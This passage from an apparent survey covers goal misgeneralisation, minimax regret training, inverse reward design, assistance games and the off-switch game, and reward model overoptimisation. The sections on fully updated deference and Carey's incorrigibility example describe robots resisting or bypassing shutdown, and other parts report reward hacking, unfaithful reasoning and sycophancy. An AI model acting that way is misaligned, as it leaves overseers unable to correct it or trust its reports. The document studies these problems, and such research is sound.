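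They also say that the agent used no new reward information in the new environment. That is true of the prudent agent, but the best agent relied on one answer from a person. That is very little to ask for, and this agent did turn back for a coin in a level where the standard agent got stuck against the wall, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the score. The prudent agent may score lower partly because it tries to satisfy both candidate goals. If collecting the coin ends the level, as in the original game, that agent should go to the right-hand end first and then come back, which gives it more chances to die.

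ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment, and no independent replication has come to light. Fortune (2023) based its report of the claim on an account from Rebecca Gorman, the company's chief executive and a co-author of the paper. Aligned AI has released *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, which others can use to test their own methods, but it covers image classifiers, not agents. The claim to have solved CoinRun is therefore the developer's own. The company's figures support the narrower claim that ACE found a useful second candidate in a game where two were enough.

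Two candidate goals would probably not be enough for the bridge builder. The candidates would have to include a standing bridge, a convincing camera image of one, and whatever people would label as a bridge. The person answering might also be unable to tell a bridge from a good fake.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Another remedy keeps a single learner but changes the levels it trains on. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) start from the case where levels that separate the two goals are rare in training. Their main example is a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning one that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training as the intended goal.

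Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward, and scale rewards so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1. In practice, ordinary training brings average reward only to within some amount ε of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the maximum in training and still pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels, and ε is 0.02. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99 in training, which is within 0.02 of the maximum, but it gets no reward after deployment if the cheese is never in the corner.

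The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The policy that training produces depends on what the network learns most easily.

Regret is the difference between the reward a policy gets and the most that any policy could get. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the levels that are worst for it:

minimise over policies π: max over levels θ of [ best possible value in θ − value of π in θ ]

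An adversary chooses the training levels. If the mouse always seeks the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's regret there is 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02, so this policy fails the training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has at most ε regret after deployment, on any mix of levels. In their main setting the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is best in every level and has no regret. A policy within ε of that one has at most ε regret on the worst levels the adversary can choose, and its regret in deployment can't be higher than that.

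The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it holds only if the reward is correct in all of them. It also assumes that the adversary finds the worst levels, although the bound weakens only gradually if the adversary is imperfect.

Training methods can only approximate this in practice. One tested method draws levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates for further training. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those levels and keeps the edited versions if the agent does badly on them. To estimate regret, the researchers compared the agent's current score on a level with its best score there so far. They also tried using the best possible score, which they could calculate exactly because the mazes were small, to see how a better estimator would do.

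They varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the agents on levels that separate the goals.

| Game | Ordinary training on random levels | Training on high-regret levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Learned the wrong goal until α was about 10% | Every method worked at 1%, and some worked below that |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Worked from about 1% | Worked at some shares too low for ordinary training |
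| Keys that open chests | Learned the wrong goal until α was about 10% | ACCEL worked at every share with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

In the third game, an agent trained where keys are scarce keeps collecting keys when they are plentiful and only a few chests remain. This wastes time, so the agent rarely gets a high score on such a level, and its best score so far is low too. The estimate of its regret is then too low, and the adversary rarely chooses the levels it should. The other failures happened mostly because levels that separate the goals were rare, and the adversary can't replay a level it has never drawn. In another experiment, ACCEL worked even when α was zero, as long as its random edits could turn an ordinary level into one that separates the goals.

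Shah and colleagues saw how much the coverage of training situations matters in a game where agents collect apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around it during training. In longer episodes, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this without changing the reward.

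More coverage would not help the bridge builder if its reward came from a camera. An adversary would then look for situations in which the agent could get a better camera image than it does, and training on those would more thoroughly teach the agent the goal of getting a good image. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may have misspecified the reward in rare cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in those cases.

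### Tests in language models

Shah and colleagues also ran an early test with a language model. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model evaluated an arithmetic expression with two unknown variables by asking the user for their values and then giving the answer. Gopher also did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. But when an expression had none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. Its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables, but every example had included a question.

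*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) is the closest recent analogue of CoinRun. It trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, much as CoinRun's training levels always put the coin at the end. Every label was correct, as every reward was in CoinRun, but the models learned to choose answers by position. This also affected their behaviour on data outside the training set.

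If the four options were in random order, a model that had learned only to choose A would fall from 100 per cent correct to 25 per cent. That drop wouldn't prove goal misgeneralisation, because the model might have lost its knowledge of the subject. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, researchers would also have to show that a little prompting or retraining restores the right answers.

A similar bias can arise without training. According to the same 2026 paper, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a prompt's examples so that the answer was always A. Accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent, and the models' written reasoning supported A without mentioning the pattern. Young (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model followed the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer did not, while the reverse happened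 in 0.5 per cent. People who check only a model's answers could therefore miss the rule it is following. But both experiments put the misleading clue in the prompt, so they show how models use and report a clue, not which goals they learn in training.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation alongside emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of examples makes a language model behave badly across many subjects. Researchers have produced this effect with harmful advice, examples of reward hacking and other data. The unwanted generalisation resembles what happened in CoinRun, but the cause may differ, because training a model on harmful advice rewards something bad, whereas the CoinRun designers rewarded only what they wanted.

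### How far the toy result carries over

Koch and colleagues say their experiments show that these failures exist and illustrate some causes, but don't prove that the failures will occur in the problems people care about. Still, most complex tasks probably meet the two conditions they name. Training has to be varied enough to produce real skill, and some proxy has to match the reward during training but not later.

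The CoinRun agent started with no knowledge of games or of what people want from them, so it had no reason to treat a coin as a more sensible goal than a wall. A language model has read about games and what people want from them, so it may learn the intended goal more easily. Wentworth hopes this is true of networks that already represent human concepts. Gopher's question about 6 shows that such knowledge doesn't always override a pattern in the examples, but Gopher is an old model and the mistake was harmless. Gopher may also have been continuing a familiar form of dialogue without pursuing any goal, and the same could be true of a model that always picks A.

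A reader of Aligned AI's announcement argued that systems would stop having this problem as they became more capable. A system able to do science would notice, when it found a coin in the middle of a level, that its past rewards fit two goals. It could then run an experiment or ask someone. This would work for an agent built like Dewey's value learner, which is uncertain about its goal. But a trained network may simply be disposed to go right, in which case noticing the ambiguity gives it no reason to ask. The agent that followed the wrong bot kept following it even though it could observe evidence against its goal at every sphere.

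## Inverse reward design and assistance games: treating the stated reward as evidence

Designers can build an agent from the start to treat its reward as a clue to what they want, which the CoinRun agent had no means of doing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward function it is given as evidence about the true one, and assume that the designer wrote it with particular training environments in mind. Like Dewey's value learner, the robot gives a probability to each candidate goal. Dewey left the rule for weighing evidence to the designers, and inverse reward design supplies one for the evidence that a stated reward provides.

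"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and the target, and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her function literally gives lava whatever score the function produces, and may drive through it. But a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so her choice of function is no evidence that lava is safe.

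### The likelihood and the posterior

Let w be a list of weights, one for each kind of terrain, and let φ count the cells of each kind on a path. The reward for the path is w·φ, which means each count times its weight, added up. The true weights are w*, but Alice writes down proxy weights w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment M, as judged by the true weights:

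P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average terrain count on the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in M, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing reward functions. Bayes's rule then gives the posterior probability that the true weights are w:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each proxy, so the researchers use two approximations. One is to sample a limited number of proxies. The other is to run inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour φ̃.

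Suppose the training map has a short route with two grass cells and two dirt cells, and a long route with six dirt cells. Dirt has a weight of −1, and the true weight of grass is equally likely to be −1 or −5. Alice can choose between two proxies, one for each route, and β is 1. She chooses the one that sends the robot along the long route.

If grass is −5, the short route is worth −12 and the long one −6, so the probability that she chooses the long route is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 0.998. If grass is −1, the short route is worth −4, and the probability of her choice is only 0.119. The posterior probability that grass is −5 therefore rises from 50 to 89 per cent. Neither route contains lava, so her choice gives no evidence about lava's weight, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior.

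### Planning for the worst case

Being unsure about lava is not enough to keep the robot off it. A robot that maximises expected reward behaves as if the average weights were the true ones, and the average for lava may be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the path whose reward is highest under the worst of them:

maximise over paths ξ: min over sampled weights w of [ w·φ(ξ) ]

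Suppose the prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. On a new map, the direct route crosses two lava cells and two dirt cells, while the detour crosses eight dirt cells.

| Weight of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| +10 | +18 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |
| Worst case | −22 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the direct route, and the worst-case planner goes round.

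The worst-case planner would also go round the new terrain if it were harmless. If the terrain were pavement with a true weight of 0, the detour would reduce the robot's reward by 6, and if it were gold with a weight of +10, by 26. The researchers acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones and suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

The worst case also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is usually arbitrary. In a preliminary comparison, the planner did best when it measured rewards relative to the average terrain in training and took the minimum separately at each step. With a separate minimum at each step, no single sample has to contain the worst weight for every kind of terrain.

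### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of each test map was lava. They measured how often a robot entered the lava.

In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava that never came on in training. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The worst-case planner headed for the target on which both sensors agreed. The "prudent" CoinRun agent was similar, but it averaged its two candidate rewards, whereas this planner counts only the worse one.

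Two harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The researchers fitted the proxy either directly to these numbers or to the output of a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method did substantially better than following the proxy literally, though they give the rates only in a chart. The method avoided lava reliably in the simple versions. Every method did worse with the classifier, partly because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target before the robot had evaluated it. The researchers also chose the proxies themselves, some of them at random, so the experiments don't test whether people's errors fit the likelihood.

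The method could help Demski's bridge builder if the candidate goals were "a bridge stands" and "the camera shows a bridge". A fake bridge would score 0 under the first goal, while a real bridge in front of the camera would score 1 under both, so a worst-case planner would build the real one. But if the candidates also include the recorded-cases goal, which gives every new bridge a score of 0, all plans have the same worst-case score and the planner has no reason to build anything.

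### Assistance games

A reward function is one of many ways to tell a robot something. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general setting, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act together and both receive the human's reward. At each step, both see the state s, choose the actions a_H and a_R, and receive

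R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The parameter θ encodes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, but both players know its prior distribution. The robot learns what the human wants without adopting those desires as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it learns to help that person get coffee but has no reason to want any itself.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if no robot were watching. In an assistance game, the human can do better by teaching the robot. Suppose the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ = 0.49. The human first makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

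| What the human makes | Value of those items | What the robot infers and makes | Value of the robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | The human prefers staples, so 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | The human likes both about equally, so 50 of each | 50 |

An expert acting alone would make two staples, but a human who takes the robot into account makes one paperclip and one staple, giving up 0.02 in reward to gain 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the human does this in the best joint strategy whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. They also simulated demonstrators with 500 different reward functions in a navigation task, and the robot learned better from paths chosen to teach than from expert paths.

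Finding the best joint strategy reduces to a single-agent planning problem with some hidden information, and the robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ. The problem is still hard to solve, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced its complexity exponentially and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. The best strategy also requires the two players to coordinate perfectly beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality.

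### The off-switch game

An assistance game can give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't.

| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human chooses "off" | Payoff if the human chooses "go ahead" |
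|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose U is either +10 or −10, and the robot gives probability p to +10. Acting at once has an expected value of 10 × (2p − 1). If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting for that choice has an expected value of 10 × (p − e).

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is wrong 10 per cent of the time |
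|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that thinks the action is probably good does better by waiting if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is (e < 1 − p). If the human is always right, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no such reason to wait.

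Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). Here a larger β means a noisier human. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choice depends on U. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. A car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car is fairly certain of its task and the child's choice would carry little information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reanalyses the game for a human the robot can't always trust to be rational.

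In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating its uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

The human's choice is the robot's only source of information in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The essay *updated deference* develops this into a general objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers to people because they know something it doesn't would usually do better to learn it from them and then act on its own.

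*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical robot that has narrowed down what people want to either red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose the two are equally likely and a world full of the right product is worth 1. Making either one, or half of each, has an expected value of 0.5. If people switch the robot off and pursue their own aims, the result might be worth 0.7 by the robot's standards. But if the robot resists, finds out which product people want and makes it, it gets 1 minus the value lost in finding out. It will accept shutdown only if that loss is above 0.3, and for a capable system the loss might be no more than the effort of asking a question.

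People in this story don't really want a world full of paperclips or staples. If the robot were converging on what they do want, its refusal to shut down would do much less harm. But people need an off switch most when the robot is converging on the wrong goal, and in that case its uncertainty gives it no lasting reason to obey. A robot that foresees how its beliefs will develop may also resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

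*updated deference* argues that if designers make the goal impossible to learn by observation, they also remove the robot's reason to defer. If people's behaviour carries no information about the goal, the robot can't expect people to serve that goal better than it would. Once it has all the evidence it can get, it acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible, just like an agent with a fixed goal.

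The 2022 essay includes replies from Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and co-wrote the papers on assistance games and the off switch. He argues that specifying a way to learn human values is much easier than working the values out directly, just as writing a square-root algorithm is easier than finding the root of a huge number in one's head. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule would be simpler, but answers that a rule that learns the wrong values would not make the system accept shutdown. Russell also maintains that the robot would in the end let people switch it off. Much therefore depends on whether designers can choose a prior and a rule for interpreting evidence that won't converge on the wrong goal.

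*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also models shutdown as an assistance game, in which the robot can defer, block its own shutdown or cause it. Besides uncertainty, the title lists incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities as requirements for safety. An agent with incomplete preferences has some outcomes that it neither ranks against each other nor considers equal. An agent with non-Archimedean utilities can value some things more than any amount of others.

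### When the true goal is missing from the hypotheses

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error can break this assumption. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

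The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5 per cent of games, the robot has the error and θ is 1, so the human gets −50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the human's average payoff is −1.05. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and treats an order to shut down only as evidence about θ.

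Carey then tries several repairs, the last of which is a version of Armstrong's indifference method.

| Change to the robot | What happens |
|---|---|
| It always obeys a shutdown order | The human asks for the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. The game is worth 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can bypass the point where people can give the order | The faulty robot bypasses it |
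| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it works properly, so the game is worth 0 |
| Shutting down pays as much as it expected from carrying on | This works if the bypass costs the robot slightly, but fails if the bypass brings a slight gain |

Carey grants that the original theorems hold if the prior and the reward function contain no errors, but people want an off switch in case there are errors. To detect such errors, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot obey every order for a while and then test whether its model predicts those orders accurately. Carey answers that a system protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has others.

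### People as noisy optimisers

Assistance games also need a model of how people act on their goals, usually a noisy optimiser that picks better actions more often than worse ones. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* objects that people may not have utility functions. They want different things at different times, and sometimes want a thing but not its consequences. Someone has to decide which of these desires count, and behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes.

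How much a robot learns from a cooperative demonstrator still depends on how noisy it expects the demonstrator to be. In the navigation task, the simulated demonstrators taught best when the robot expected moderate noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that predict the same path.

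Researchers can instead fit the model of the human to recordings of people. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches in the video game Minecraft, where players build with blocks. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and measured how well each model predicted the next action.

| Model of a person building alone | Prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) | Share of the house finished after 5 minutes |
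|---|---|---|
| Noisy optimiser, trained on reward | 12.23 | 96% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The noisy optimiser built far too fast and predicted people badly. The imitator predicted them best but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated. The combined model came close to people on both measures, so the researchers used it for their main experiments.

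### AssistanceZero

In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, a human and an assistant build a house together in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Only the human can see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players receive +1 for each block correctly placed or removed and −1 for each block wrongly placed or removed.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. Such a search requires knowing what will happen next and how much reward it will bring, and here both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. The search uses these predictions to sample human actions and to average the reward over likely plans. As in AlphaZero, the network also suggests actions and estimates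 future reward.

The network's predictions tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25 to 18 per cent, though the margins of error overlap.

They compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from its rewards, and with two imitators. One learned to predict what the human would do without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next lines. The other also learned to copy an expert human assistant. All four worked with simulated humans on houses they hadn't seen in training.

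| Simulated human | Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, first version | 203 | 0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 191 | 7% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
| Imitation with planning | None | 245 | – |
| Imitation with planning | Imitator of the human | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation with planning | Imitator of an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
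| Imitation with planning | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

PPO learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early attempts were wrong and its reward also varied with the human's moves. The best version of PPO counted only the reward from the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting.

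Sixteen people then each built a house once alone, once with the imitator of an expert, once with AssistanceZero and once with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, breaking similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones.

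Critics had complained that assistance games work only with a handful of goals, and these results show that they can work with more. The results don't address the objections from Carey and *updated deference*, because the true plan was always among the possible plans, the reward counted real blocks, and nobody tried to switch the assistant off.

Two papers from July 2026 address the computation needed to find good strategies. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) presents a method that a robot can run while it acts. The method is exact for problems where one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who learn over repeated interactions. Its efficient algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best joint policy. No efficient algorithm can guarantee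 a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train language models on people's judgements, because RLHF has people compare single responses and they thought a single Minecraft move, such as a step to the left, would be hard to judge. They suggest that assistance games could eventually replace RLHF. A language model would talk with a simulated user whose task it doesn't know at first, and a second model that knows the task would judge the result. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and would gain less from fooling the user, though it could still gain from fooling the judge.

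## Reward models for language models: optimising a learned goal under uncertainty

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs, then train a language model to produce outputs that score highly on it. The reward model is a learned goal, like the goal classifier in Demski's bridge builder, but here researchers have measured what happens when a system optimises it.

### From comparisons to scores

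A reward model takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number, r(x, y). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that people prefer one output to the other. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still gives it as the usual formulation:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

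Suppose the reward model gives one summary a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. If a rater does prefer it, training widens the gap slightly. If the rater prefers the other summary, training narrows the gap by about 2.7 times as much, because the prediction was further off. If 90 per cent of raters prefer the first summary, the gap settles at about 2.2, where the predicted probability is also 90 per cent.

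The predicted preference probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine a zero point. The size of a gap reflects how consistently people prefer one output to another, not how much better that output is. If every rater slightly preferred the tidier of two answers, training would keep widening the gap between the two scores.

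Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n candidate outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developers adjust the language model's policy π to maximise

average r(x, y) − λ × KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the policy before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier they have become. The number λ sets the penalty for moving. For best-of-n sampling, the usual estimate of the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

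### Why optimisation leaves the data behind

A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of a fixed set of outputs and tested on more outputs of the same kind. Optimisation then favours outputs that score higher than almost everything in that set. Some of them score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two effects. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed. If the variance of the error is a third of the variance of the quality, then on average 75 per cent of any gain in score is a gain in quality, and the other 25 per cent comes from selecting errors that happen to raise the score. The score therefore overstates the improvement, but quality still rises with it on average.

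Quality can fall if, for example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimisation may then produce answers longer than any that people compared, at lengths where extra words stop helping.

The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point but doesn't correct the reward model. It also discourages real improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the compared outputs generally don't come from the initial policy, so even staying near that policy doesn't guarantee accurate scores.

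### Measuring the turning point

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this effect systematically. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

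The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted these curves to the change in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the gain wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or about 150 candidates. If β is 0.20, the peak is a quarter higher and comes at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then held on new data with up to 60,000.

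Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, so the formula predicts that the gold score peaks later and higher with larger proxies. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though these effects followed no simple rule. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons barely helped, but training on 8,000 different ones did help.

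The size of the language model mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

One riddle from the best-of-n experiment asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy had 12 million parameters.

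| Candidates | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for single questions don't follow the average curve closely, and this one recovers at the end. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people really want. Even a perfect proxy would have learned only the "whatever people would label" reading of the goal.

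### What later measurements confirm

Later experiments have found the same rise and fall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with a different family of models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted them about equally well. The general shape is therefore better established than either formula.

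Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule for the amount of data. They model outputs as having independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit grows very slowly with data. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 per cent. Developers should therefore let K grow roughly as the logarithm of M, because a policy that moves further than the data support risks overoptimisation.

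Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, while plain ln M explained 99.0 per cent. When the labels were noisy, ln M did slightly better for that proxy. The experiment therefore supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The theory also assumes that each output's quality is independent of every other's, so it can't represent a fault such as overrating all long answers. The researchers did not test human preferences or train a policy by reinforcement learning.

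### Features that reward models wrongly rely on

Earlier research found that reward models favour long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, show that this has changed in some newer models. They tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a correct answer padded to more than twice the length. An older model did no better than chance at identifying the short correct answers but did well with the padded ones. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was padded. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports reward models that gave longer mathematical answers lower scores.

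All five models were biased against expressions of uncertainty. They tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer included such an admission, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Fein and colleagues also found biases related to the order of the options, the writing style of particular language models, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

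One way to reduce a bias in a reward model is to find a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks the unwanted feature and subtract it before the model computes its score. This worked for length, uncertainty and order, but worked less well for sycophancy and writing style.

Better instructions for the labeller don't always remove a bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the judgements of an AI that was given a written constitution to follow. The constitution explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet the reward model learned to reward it. In another version, the designers fixed in advance which features could raise or lower the score. This avoids the problem, but only for features they thought to list.

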